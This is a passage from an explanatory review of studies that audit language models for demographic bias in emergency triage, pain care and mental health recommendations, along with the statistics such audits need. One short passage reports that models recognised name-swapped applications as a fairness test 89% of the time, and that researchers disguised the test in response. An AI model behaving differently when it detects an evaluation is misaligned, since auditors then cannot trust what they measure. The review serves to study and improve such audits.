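net direction = (pairs where w > m − pairs where w < m) / N

mean shift = sum of (w − m) / N

The flip rate counts every change, in either direction. The net direction is positive if the woman gets the less urgent rating more often than the man does. The mean shift also reflects how far each rating moves, so a change from level 2 to level 4 counts twice as much as a change from 2 to 3.

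### Why a 12% flip rate is not 12% bias

Now suppose the model chooses only between "go now" and "wait", and the audit has 1,000 pairs. Swapping the man for a woman changes 120 answers, 70 towards less urgent and 50 towards more urgent. The flip rate is 12%, and the net direction is 2% towards less urgent. The auditor then sends the original 1,000 messages again, unchanged, and 90 answers change. The noise floor is 9%, so most of the 120 changes would probably have happened anyway.

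It is tempting to subtract 9 from 12 and call the bias 3%, but that is wrong too. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, explain why. In a given case, let p be the probability that the model tells the man to wait and q the probability that it tells the woman to wait. Their answers differ if one of them gets "wait" and the other doesn't:

P(answers differ) = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

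Sending the same message twice produces different answers with probability 2p(1 − p) for the man and 2q(1 − q) for the woman. Those are the two noise floors, and the first equation rearranges to:

P(answers differ) = average of the two noise floors + (q − p)²

When the model treats the two patients differently, the flip rate rises only by the square of the difference in probability. If the model were 2 percentage points more likely to tell the woman to wait than the man in every case, the flip rate would rise by 0.02², or 0.0004, from 9% to 9.04%. No audit of realistic size would detect that increase, yet 20 more women in every 1,000 would be told to wait. A flip rate no higher than the noise floor is therefore not evidence of fairness.

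The extra 3 points in the example would require effects of around 17 points per case (the square root of 0.03). Since the net direction is only 2%, those effects would have to favour the man in some cases and the woman in others. The 3 points could also be due to chance, or to a higher noise floor for the woman's messages than for the man's. The auditor re-ran only the man's messages, so can't tell which explanation is right.

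Direction needs a separate test. If sex made no difference, each of the 120 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

z = (70 − 50) / √(70 + 50) ≈ 1.8

Researchers usually call a result significant only if z is at least 1.96. Coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven about 7% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the model under-triages women. A larger test would be worth running, since an audit needs about 2,350 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points.

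All these calculations assume 1,000 separate cases. Running 50 cases 20 times each also produces 1,000 pairs, but they provide much less evidence about how the model treats patients in general.

### How often models disagree with themselves

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the noise floor with FairMedAgent, a program that takes a model through triage, ordering tests, reassessing the patient, prescribing and writing notes. In August 2026, they ran 16 invented cases ten times each, unchanged, on a service that identified itself as Claude Haiku 4.5. Decisions differed in 8.7% of comparisons between runs of the same case. The rate was 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for whether to be cautious with a controlled drug. The model had no criteria for the drug decision, so part of that disagreement may come from an unclear question.

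Across six models, the noise floor ranged from 2.5% for Qwen3 4B to 23.7% for Phi-3 Mini, although both are small models of almost the same size. An auditor can't reuse a noise floor measured on another model, or even on another decision by the same model.

The noise was also concentrated in a few cases. Of the 96 combinations of case and decision, 75 had the same result in all ten runs. A flip rate therefore depends heavily on how many borderline cases the auditor chose, and adding easy cases would lower it without making the model fairer. This is a good reason not to compare flip rates from audits that used different cases.

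A four-case pilot in August shows how easily noise could be mistaken for bias. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions. Sending the reference description a second time changed 5 of 24. The researchers later found that they had reworded one instruction in the reference runs, which may also have affected the comparison.

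Setting the temperature to 0 removes much of the noise, but not always all of it. At that setting, three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer gave identical answers every time. However, gpt-oss-20b, which they reached through a commercial service, still changed 2.3% of its decisions. An audit at temperature 0 can also turn a tiny difference in probability into a changed decision every time, so it is a poor guide to how a product that samples its answers will behave.

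### Different cues, different verdicts

The auditor also has to decide how to signal the patient's group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four demographic cues: a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation with someone from the group, and a plain statement such as "User is a Black male". They sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2, asking for advice about health, salaries and the law. The health prompts described symptoms and asked whether to seek care.

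In eight of the nine combinations of model and subject, one cue raised the share of "yes" answers (or the suggested salary) for Black users relative to white users while another lowered it, and sampling error couldn't explain the disagreement. Gender cues also conflicted in eight of the nine. An auditor who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of the cues about the direction of the gap 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

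The gaps for names and earlier conversations were mostly close to zero, so these reversals don't mean that the models have large biases in opposite directions. Each list of names produced 888,000 health prompts, enough to make a very small gap detectable. The majority of the cues could also be wrong.

The conflict arises partly because models often miss a cue. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time from a stated label, but only 9.7% of the time from dialect and less than 2% of the time from an earlier conversation. For names, the figure was between 8.6% and 35.6%, depending on the list of names. An audit that uses names and finds no bias may therefore have tested a cue that the model mostly missed.

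A cue can also change the advice without signaling race to the model. OLMo 2 never guessed that a user was Black from African American dialect, yet dialect affected its answers more than those of the other models. Rewriting a message in a dialect changes its grammar and reading level, and the researchers compared it with standard English, not with a dialect typical of white speakers. A gap that appears with dialect but not with a stated label is therefore only weak evidence that post-training has hidden a racial bias. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting each one separately, which seems right because an average could hide a gap affecting everyone who writes in a particular dialect.

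### The form of the question

An earlier benchmark on charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. If this pattern held generally, a triage tool could pass an audit of the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) levels it assigns to individual patients and still treat patients unfairly when it ranks them in a waiting room.

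Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage but did not find it. They sent 40,726 requests to five models (Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Gemini 3.1 Pro), using applications that differed only in the person's name. In triage, patients with Black names scored 0.003 points higher than patients with white names on a five-point urgency scale, well within the margin of error.

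The order of the list had a clearer effect. Being listed first gave a patient an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference in the rankings. The study was too imprecise to show which effect is really larger. But an auditor who always put the white patient first could easily mistake that advantage for racial bias.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. When four applications differed only in the names, the models ranked them equal every time, and when asked what the request was for, they described it as a fairness test 89% of the time. Recognising the test may not explain the equal ranks, because the models did exactly the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. They may simply rank otherwise identical applications equally. To get around this, Vohra and Ravikiran hid the names among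 applications of varying quality. The models then said unprompted that it was a fairness test only 2% of the time.

Even careful auditors can end up comparing different applications. In one part of the study, rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points, but the schedule had accidentally assigned Black names to weaker applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, the effect was 0.01 points.

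### When an audit finds nothing

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, a 5% threshold would produce 1.8 "significant" results on average, and at least one 84% of the time. With enough groups, cases and models, at least one difference will nearly always appear significant by chance.

They therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. It sorts the results by p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference, and sets stricter thresholds for smaller p-values. With 36 comparisons, if only one result passes, its p-value must be below about 0.0014 instead of 0.05. None of the 36 results met the corrected threshold. However, the correction also makes real differences harder to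 detect.

"No significant difference" means only that the audit didn't find one. In the example with 1,000 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the net direction runs from −0.1% to 4.1%. Those results are compatible with no bias, but also with a model that tells about 40 more women than men to wait per 1,000 pairs.

To support a claim of no meaningful difference, the auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor first sets a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore, and the model passes only if the data rule out anything larger. In practice, the 90% confidence interval has to lie entirely inside the margin. In the example, the interval runs from 0.2% to 3.8%, so the model passes with a margin of 5 points and fails with a margin of 3. Statistics can't determine the right margin, though even 3 points seems like a lot for possible heart attacks.

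Vohra and Ravikiran took their margins from the differences in the charitable aid benchmark. For hiring, they ruled out a ranking penalty for Black names larger than 0.052 places, which is inside their margin of 0.067. They couldn't do this for triage rankings, where the smallest difference the study could reliably detect was 0.232 places. They also planted artificial biases in the triage rankings to test their method. It estimated a planted bias of 0.50 at 0.48, but couldn't distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. Their results are therefore good evidence against a large name-based bias, but don't rule out a small one in how models rank patients.

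### Human raters

Most counterfactual audits ask for a number or a yes-or-no answer, because a program can compare those automatically. But chatbots usually write paragraphs, and two answers might both recommend seeing a doctor while only one suggests the patient is probably just anxious.

Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, developed Google's method for judging full answers. Raters look for six kinds of bias:

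- inaccurate information for some groups
- leaving out some groups' experiences
- stereotypes
- ignoring social causes of poor health
- accepting a prejudiced assumption in the question
- withholding information or opportunities from some groups

Raters can assess one answer, compare two answers to the same question, or compare answers to a pair of questions that differ only in a detail such as the patient's race. For those pairs, they also judge whether the ideal answers should differ, so not every difference counts as a fault.

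The researchers collected 17,099 ratings, mainly of Med-PaLM 2, a Google medical model from 2023. On 102 pairs of human-written questions, physicians reported bias in 12.7% of ratings and health equity experts in 18.3%. Raters within each group also often disagreed with each other.

Raters also missed clear errors. Med-PaLM 2 repeated the false claim about racial differences in skin thickness, and only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts marked the answer as biased. The true rate of bias in these answers could therefore be higher than the measured rate. But many of the questions were deliberately provocative. Equity experts found bias in 12.6% of answers to the toolbox's questions and only 3.0% of answers to ordinary health searches. The study also used one fixed prompt and one answer per question, so it did not measure how much the results vary by chance.

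### Exam questions written to cause errors

Exam questions avoid the disagreement between raters because each has a known answer. *FairMedQA* (2025) takes 801 exam questions, removes signs of the patient's sex and makes six versions of each, describing the patient as Black, white, female, male, low-income or high-income, for a total of 4,806. Across 12 models, accuracy differed between paired groups by 3 to 19 percentage points, at least 12 points more than on an earlier benchmark of the same kind.

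Much of that increase comes from how the versions were written. A language model wrote each one and GPT-4o-mini answered it. If the answer didn't show bias, the first model tried again with feedback, for up to three rounds. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but it can't measure how often bias affects ordinary patients.

The versions also differ in more than the label. One question concerns a man with bladder cancer who has ringing in his ears after chemotherapy, and the right answer depends on recognising the drug as cisplatin, a standard treatment. In the white version, he attends a nationally recognised cancer centre, while in the Black version he attends a community clinic and his insurance has ruled out certain standard treatments. The insurance restriction is a clue about which drug he received, so a model could change its answer for a reason other than race. In an early round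 of testing, accuracy differed between the Black and white versions by 14.9 points for GPT-4.1 and 29.1 for Qwen-Max, but those figures combine the effect of race with the effects of the other changes.

### Was the changed advice wrong?

If a model recommends hospital for the man with the tight chest and waiting for the woman, it may have under-triaged her or over-triaged him. A flip rate counts both errors the same way, although under-triage is usually more dangerous.

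Gourabathina and colleagues took the majority verdict of three physicians on the original case as the right answer, then measured how often each model missed necessary care and how often it recommended care the patient didn't need. Physicians also judged the rewritten versions, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The researchers then repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same after the rewrite. Across changes to the patient's gender and tone, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and Qwen2.5-32B's by 13.0. A real change in the patient's needs is unlikely to explain those drops, though a physician can give the same yes-or-no verdict on two cases that differ medically.

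Physicians can also share a model's bias, and a test that measures agreement with them would then miss it. Young and Matthews describe a triage audit that used patients' outcomes as the standard instead. Outcomes are a better standard if staff record them equally well for every group, but staff may not record hospital admissions equally well.

### Long conversations and real users

Auditors often take their cases from public collections of health questions, which don't closely resemble real use. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to classify 18,707 consumer questions from six such collections. Of these, 91.9% were single messages with no further conversation. Only 6.4% concerned children and 4.6% concerned people over 65, even though people aged 65 and over in the United States visit doctors' offices more than three times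 as often as those aged 18 to 44.

Counterfactual audits also use identical wording for both patients, although real patients describe their symptoms in their own words. If women describe a heart attack differently from men, or are more likely to play it down, a model could underestimate how urgently they need care and still pass every test that swaps "man" for "woman". In the British trial described earlier, the models nearly always named the right condition when researchers typed in the full scenario. Members of the public using the same models did no better than people without a chatbot, and they often left out necessary details.

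Longer conversations are harder to audit than single messages. A chatbot might ask a man whether his pain spreads to his arm, but ask a woman with the same symptoms whether she has been under stress. Their replies would give the chatbot different clinical facts, and its later advice could be reasonable given those facts. An auditor who compared only the final answers might find nothing wrong with either. The bias would be in the choice of question, which an audit of single messages does not test.

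## Do models rate identical patients differently when race, sex or income is stated?

Some models do, but the differences in their urgency ratings are mostly a few percentage points and don't always disadvantage the same group. Different audits have found models rating Black and homeless patients as more urgent, rating women with chest pain as less urgent, or rating all groups the same. The gaps are much larger when researchers ask about mental health care instead of urgency.

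### Nine models and 1.7 million answers

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) gave nine models emergency department cases and changed only the description of the patient. The models were GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, and eight open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 families. Each model decided whether the patient was urgent, which tests to run, whether to admit the patient and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment. A control version left out race, gender, income, housing and sexual orientation.

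That first version had 500 cases, 23 groups and 432,000 answers. The final version, which *Nature Medicine* published in April 2025, had 1,000 cases, 32 patient backgrounds and more than 1.7 million answers, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an announcement from Mount Sinai, the medical school behind the study.

The effects on triage were small. Across the nine models in the first version, Black, Native American, homeless and transgender patients got an "urgent" rating 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more often than control patients. Individually, only two models showed a significant change in urgency. Llama-3.1-70B rated Black and Native American patients as more urgent, and Gemma-2-9B did the same for homeless patients. Nine models and 23 groups gave 207 comparisons, so chance could easily produce three significant results. But the test did not account for every group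 having the same cases, and that omission makes real differences harder to detect.

The published version is stronger evidence. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a later paper that reviews it, reports that the patterns appeared in all nine models and remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The effects on mental health assessments were much larger. In the first version, the models recommended one 2.5 to 32 percentage points more often for bisexual, gay, homeless and transgender patients than for control patients. GPT-4o's average answer to this yes-or-no question rose by 0.84 when the patient was homeless, so it must have recommended an assessment for at least 84% of homeless patients. The patients had chest pain, fevers or injuries. Two physicians reviewed cases where most of the models had changed their answer and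 found no clinical reason for an assessment.

In one of those cases, a 45-year-old had back pain after lifting a heavy box. The models switched to recommending a mental health assessment when the patient was described as gay, bisexual or transgender, and also when the patient was described as heterosexual. The "heterosexual" label had this effect in four of the five examples that Omar and colleagues list. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from mentioning sexuality at all, perhaps because models treat any detail in a medical case as relevant. Comparing labelled patients with an unlabelled one can't separate this from the effect of belonging to a particular group. The particular group also matters, because gay, bisexual and transgender patients got the recommendation more often than heterosexual patients.

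Summaries of the published paper report that models recommended these assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients, but they differ on the baseline. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* compares these patients with other groups, while Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* compares the recommendations with what was clinically indicated. Sexual minorities do have a higher risk of mental disorders, and Gomes-Mendes (2026) cites UK studies in which their odds were 1.4 to 2.0 times as high. Odds of a disorder and rates of referral are different measures, but a sixfold gap looks far too large for that difference in risk to justify. The difference also has little bearing on whether a patient with a strained back needs an assessment.

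Some of the same researchers later found a similar pattern in gastroenterology. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 100 invented cases of stomach and bowel trouble in June 2025. The odds of a mental health recommendation were 1.49 times as high for low-income patients as for patients with no sociodemographic description, and 1.63 times as high for Black homeless patients. If, for example, the models made this recommendation for 30% of patients with no description, an odds ratio of 1.63 would mean they made it for 41% of Black homeless patients.

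### Is more urgent care a benefit?

The models sent Black and homeless patients to urgent care more often, but this helps only patients whose illness is urgent. For the others it is over-triage. Omar and colleagues measured differences from the control version, so we can't tell from their triage figures whether the higher ratings were more often helpful or over-triage. They warn that over-triage of marginalised groups could strain hospitals and add to those groups' mistrust of them.

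If nurses under-triage some of these groups, a model that over-triages them might balance the average without correcting the errors for individual patients. Suppose nurses wrongly make 5 in every 100 Black patients wait, and a model moves 5 in every 100 forward because of the word "Black". Unless the model happens to pick the same five people, there could be up to ten errors instead of five.

The mental health recommendations are harder to defend. The models answered each question separately, so recommending an assessment didn't replace recommending urgent care. But another published example was a 70-year-old with severe chest pain spreading to the back, which can mean a tear in the body's main artery. A note recommending a mental health assessment for that patient could lead a busy doctor to consider anxiety first.

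### Income and scans

Income affected the models' test recommendations more than their urgency ratings. Models recommended advanced imaging, such as CT and MRI scans, more often for high-income patients. They more often advised no further testing for low-income patients. In the first version of the audit, the largest gap was in Qwen2-72B. On a scale from 0 (no tests) to 3 (advanced imaging), its average answer was 0.22 higher for high-income patients than for the control patients.

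Richer patients also get more tests in human medicine, so the models could well have learned this pattern from their training text. It could harm both groups, because an unnecessary scan can expose a patient to radiation and reveal harmless abnormalities that lead to more procedures. The harm is probably greater for low-income patients, since a missing scan can mean a missed diagnosis.

AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, describes a similar audit in which ten models gave 3.4 million answers about 1,000 cases of acute pain. The models gave low-income and unemployed patients higher addiction-risk scores and recommended opioids for them less often. They also rated Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients as high addiction risks, yet recommended more or stronger opioids for them, which is hard to explain as consistent medical reasoning.

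### Swapping men and women in triage records

*EQUITRIAGE* (May 2026) tests triage much more directly. Young and Matthews took real records from a Boston emergency department, added invented first names, and made a second version of each with the opposite sex and a new name. Five models assigned an ESI level to both versions in 9,346 pairs, at a temperature of 0. The table includes the net direction, calculated from their flip rates and ratios with the formula in the previous section. A positive figure means the woman more often got the less urgent level.

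| Model | Flip rate | Flips against women for each flip against men | Net direction | Flip rate with name, age and sex removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | −1.8% | 63.5% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | −0.5% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | +4.4% | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | +1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | +0.5% | 4.8% |

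Young and Matthews treated any flip rate above 5% as more than random variation, and all five models exceeded it. In the last column, the patient's name, age and sex have been removed, so the two versions in a pair should be identical and any remaining flips are noise. DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron changed their answers about as often without these details as with them, or more often, so it is doubtful that their flip rates show more than random variation. The comparison isn't perfect, because removing a patient's age may make a case harder to judge and the answers less stable. Young and Matthews measured the noise floor directly only for Gemini, where it was 0.4%.

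The direction of the flips is better evidence of bias. When DeepSeek's answers for a pair differed, it gave the woman the less urgent level more than twice as often as the man, whereas noise alone would have split the flips evenly. The difference was about 44 more women than men in every 1,000 pairs. Gemini's flips leaned the same way, but less strongly. The split for Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano was consistent with no bias, and Nemotron gave men the less urgent level slightly more often.

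Young and Matthews say their effects are much larger than those in an earlier French audit of more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux. In that audit, a language model gave patients a less severe score about 2.1% more often when the record described them as female. But Young and Matthews are comparing a ratio of 2.15 with a difference of 2.1%. The net differences for DeepSeek (4.4%) and Gemini (1.7%) are on either side of the French figure, so the two audits roughly agree.

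### Women with chest pain

The gap was widest for chest pain. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent than the man in 91 pairs and the man less urgent in 10. For Gemini, the ratio was 4.8 to 1. If the eight types of complaint in the sample were equally common, DeepSeek's net difference was about 7 in every 100 chest pain cases.

Some of this could reflect a real difference in base rates, since men have more heart attacks than women of the same age. But that difference justifies a different level only if it moves the risk across the threshold for waiting safely, and possible heart attacks belong at level 2 for both sexes. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) also note in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* that the ESI guidelines have no explicit rules for adjusting a level by sex or race. Young and Matthews didn't check whether the women with chest pain whom DeepSeek rated lower were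 at lower risk.

Gemini slightly favoured women between 18 and 44, but past 65 it gave the less urgent level to the woman about twice as often as to the man. This is puzzling because human care seems to fail younger women most. In a study that Young and Matthews cite, women under 50 in hospital with a heart attack died at more than twice the rate of men their age, but the gap disappeared by about age 75. So Gemini isn't simply copying the best-known human disparity.

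DeepSeek's calibration gap of 0.013 between men and women, mentioned earlier, looks less surprising given how little a systematic bias can affect admission rates. Among patients it put at level 3, 43% were later admitted to hospital, compared with about 58% at level 2. If 5% of the women at level 3 really belonged at level 2, their admission rate would rise only from 43% to about 43.8%. A bias of this size barely affects calibration, so a hospital that checked only calibration would probably miss it.

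Young and Matthews also tried to separate the effect of the patient's name from that of the stated sex. For DeepSeek, changing only the sex still put women at a disadvantage (1.57 to 1), while changing only the name favored neither sex by much. Oddly, replacing each name with another typical of the same sex and race changed 18.5% of Gemini's answers, more than replacing both name and sex did. But the researchers ran these extra tests through a different online service from the main audit, and all three tests changed 18% to 19% of Gemini's answers. The different service may have caused many of those changes.

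### Race and sex together

A model could show no average difference between women and men, or between Black and white patients, and still treat Black women differently. Lee and colleagues tested for this with records from the same Boston hospital. They described each patient in 12 ways, combining two sexes with six racial groups, which produced 2,280 cases. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 then assigned ESI levels.

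GPT-4o-mini showed the largest gap that the researchers highlight. It gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and white men with the same symptoms 3.05, where a lower number means more urgent. That difference of about two-thirds of a level is far larger than any in *EQUITRIAGE*. Claude 3 Haiku also rated Native Hawaiian women as the most urgent, at 2.17.

Lee and colleagues write that white men came last in every model, but their table shows this for only three of the seven: Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Sonnet, where white and Asian men tied for last. American Indian patients of both sexes came last in GPT-4o, and Black men came last in Gemini 2.0 Flash. The differences in Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini were not significant for sex, race or the two combined.

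The researchers suggest that post-training may have taught some models to favour certain groups, since the results are mostly the reverse of the usual healthcare disparities. That could explain part of the pattern, but not why Claude 3 Haiku put Native Hawaiian women first and American Indian men last. Both groups are small and face serious disadvantages in US healthcare, so training that generally favoured minorities should have helped both. Nobody has tested the explanation by comparing the same model before and after post-training.

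### ChatGPT Health

Most audits test a model directly, without the instructions and safeguards of a finished product. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health through its website between 9 and 11 January 2026. Their records listed a version of GPT-5-mini as the underlying model. They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without test results, and submitted each of the 60 cases under 16 conditions. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as having no insurance. ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now.

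The table compares answers with and without each detail. In "clear" cases, physicians agreed that the patient needed care within 48 hours. In borderline cases, either of two neighbouring levels was acceptable.

| Detail added | Under-triage in clear cases | Advice shifted in borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
| Patient is Black | 14.3% → 17.0% | 9.6% → 7.1% |
| Patient is a woman | 14.3% → 17.0% | 7.5% → 9.2% |
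| Someone plays down the symptoms | 17.9% → 13.4% | 3.3% → 13.3% |
| Barrier to care | 17.0% → 14.3% | 7.1% → 9.6% |

Only one of these eight differences was significant after correction. The odds that the advice shifted in a borderline case were 11.7 times as high when someone had played down the symptoms (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6). The true effect could be much smaller or larger, but it is unlikely to be zero.

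The results for race and sex are too imprecise to be reassuring. The odds ratio for under-triage of Black patients was 1.96, with an interval from 0.51 to 7.53, so the data are compatible with anything from about half the odds of under-triage to more than seven times the odds.

More answers of the same kind wouldn't have helped much, because so few scenarios produced any errors. ChatGPT Health gave 35 under-triaged answers in the clear cases, and 28 of them concerned one scenario, a 36-year-old having an asthma attack. That scenario had only 32 answers in total, so the product nearly always got it wrong, however the patient was described. The race result therefore mostly measures whether the word "Black" changed the advice in that scenario.

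The same problem affects the study's best-known result. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. That figure is 33 of 64 answers (52%) from two scenarios, with 28 errors for the asthma attack and 5 for diabetic ketoacidosis. In four textbook emergencies, including a stroke and a severe allergic reaction, ChatGPT Health made no errors in 128 answers. The study gives good evidence that it mishandled this asthma attack in January 2026, but a poor estimate of how often it missed emergencies in general.

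The comparison by race is also flawed because the prompt described Black patients as Black but left white patients' race unstated. As in the example of the heterosexual patient with a sore back, any difference could have come from mentioning a demographic detail at all. OpenAI has since released newer models, so the results may not apply to the current product.

### When a large audit finds no difference in pain care

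The November 2026 pain audit by Young and Matthews, which detected no effect of names or demographic labels, is the best evidence against a large bias in recent models. They collected 58,080 answers from 24 configurations of 17 models and made 1,386 comparisons between each group and white men on the same case. If there were no real differences, up to 69 comparisons would pass a 5% significance threshold on average. Only 25 did, and none remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study.

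One apparent bias in the first part of the audit seems to have come from a single name. Google's Gemma 3 12B rated every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's. The researchers used two names for white men, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. On the 0-to-10 scale, the other groups' pain ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but differed from Todd Walsh's by only 0.01. These differences are so small that they may just be noise.

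A weaker correction, applied within each model, left six differences, all of which favoured Black patients and appeared only when the prompt stated race. For instance, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated Black men's pain 0.15 points higher than white men's, and with reasoning switched on it offered Black men an opioid 10 percentage points more often. The pain difference is too small to matter to a patient, but the opioid difference might matter if it is real.

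The evidence that models treat identical patients alike is strongest for pain ratings. On the 50 clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain rating were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. For decisions to offer an opioid, only 170 of 238 differences were equivalent to zero within 5 percentage points. Some models could therefore still have a bias in opioid decisions as large as DeepSeek-V3.1's bias in triage.

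The choice of model made a much larger difference to the treatment recommended. For white men in the same cases, Llama 3.2 3B recommended the higher opioid dose in 93% of answers and Gemma 3 12B in 6%. Running Gemma through an online service, at higher numerical precision than on the researchers' own computer, raised its figure by about 25 percentage points. Anyone who audits one version of a model may therefore learn very little about what another version will recommend.

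### Why do the audits disagree?

The 2025 systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* calls demographic bias in these models pervasive. According to *EQUITRIAGE*, more than 90% of the studies in that review reported gender or racial bias. Such a tally can mislead because an audit where Black patients wait longer and one where they wait less both count as finding racial bias.

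Young and Matthews suggest that newer training methods have removed the most obvious forms of bias, at least in short tasks like theirs. GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed differences in pain treatment that the 2026 models mostly don't. Vohra and Ravikiran also found almost no difference by name in the urgency scores of five 2026 models. But DeepSeek-V3.1 is newer than any model in Lee and colleagues' study and still rated women as less urgent. The audits used different cases and questions as well as different models, so they can't show that a model's age explains the results. That would require running the same audit on successive versions of one model.

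Differences in the task are a better-supported explanation, because some audits changed only the task. Omar and colleagues gave the same models the same cases and labels, and the largest effect was 1.8 points for urgency but 32 points for mental health assessments. This is likely because a patient's symptoms and vital signs mostly determine how urgent the case is but provide little information about their mental health, so the model relies more on the label. The pain audit also fits this explanation, because clinical facts explained 79% to 99% of the variation in pain ratings on the clinician-written cases, leaving little for a patient's race to explain.

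If that is right, the bias should be worst in vague or borderline cases. Such cases are common in messages to a chatbot, which has no examination or blood test results to use. The sharp gap in chest pain may be an example, since chest pain can mean a heart attack or a pulled muscle. None of these audits tested whether the gap grew as cases became more ambiguous, though this would be fairly easy to do.

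How race is indicated probably also explains some of the disagreement, since Tonneau and colleagues found that models often miss the race a name is meant to signal. In the pain audit, the difference between Black and white patients was slightly larger when race was stated than when a name suggested it.

Some of the conflict between results comes only from how bias is measured. Nemotron has the worst flip rate in *EQUITRIAGE* but a smaller directional bias than DeepSeek, so the two measures rank the models differently. Small studies also miss small effects. Lee and colleagues found no significant sex difference in Gemini 2.0 Flash using 190 patients, while *EQUITRIAGE* found a net difference of 1.7% in Gemini-3-Flash using 9,346 pairs. The smaller study would probably have missed a difference of that size, so the results don't show that the newer Gemini is more biased.

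The audits make a large, consistent racial penalty in triage look unlikely for the models they tested. The evidence that models rate women with chest pain as less urgent is more worrying, because the effect appeared clearly in two models from different companies and could delay treatment for heart attacks. This finding still needs to be repeated with current models and several runs of each case, and checked against what was wrong with the patients. The two audits of the most recent models (Vohra and Ravikiran; Young and Matthews) did not include the leading companies' most capable ones.

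## Which other details about a patient change the urgency a model assigns?

In three 2026 studies that tested race alongside other details, a patient's history or the wording of the record changed models' judgments more than race did. For example, the record of the woman with the tight chest might leave out her race and income but mention that she came to the emergency department 17 times last year, once stayed in a psychiatric ward and "insists" her pain is severe. None of these details names a protected group, but people who are poor or disabled are more likely to have them in their records. A nurse might have a good medical reason to act on some of them, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a fault.

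### When a social detail is medically relevant

As with age and sex, a detail justifies a different urgency if it changes the chance of serious illness, given the symptoms, enough to cross the threshold for action. But triage also covers where a patient should get care, and a social detail can matter for that even if it has no bearing on the illness. Someone who sleeps in a car and has no phone can't follow advice to rest at home and call back if the fever rises. A hospital could sensibly keep that patient overnight without rating the fever as more urgent.

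Psychiatric history is harder to judge, because it can raise a patient's risk or make a dangerous condition harder to recognize. Some psychiatric medicines disturb the heart's rhythm, and a person who has attempted suicide may be in danger for reasons they leave out of a message about chest pain. But panic attacks also cause chest pain, so a history of them makes a heart attack a less likely explanation for any one episode. Suppose 10 of every 100 episodes of a certain kind of chest pain are heart attacks. If people with panic disorder have just as many heart attacks but three times as many harmless episodes, 10 of every 280 of their episodes are heart attacks, or 3.6%.

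That difference in risk is real, but a 3.6% chance of a heart attack still calls for an immediate ECG. A model that told these patients to wait at home because their risk is lower would be giving dangerous advice. Doctors call this mistake diagnostic overshadowing, which means blaming a new symptom on a known condition and not looking for other causes.

The table applies the same reasoning to five details, with hypothetical examples.

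| Detail | A change it could justify | A dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Homelessness | A bed or a same-day visit, because the patient can't recover safely outdoors | Assuming that the patient mainly wants shelter |
| Psychiatric history | Questions about self-harm and medicines | Putting chest pain down to panic |
| Frequent visits | A search for a chronic illness that is getting worse | Assuming that this visit is like the last one |
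| Substance use | Checks for overdose, withdrawal or an infection from injecting | Assuming that the patient only wants drugs |
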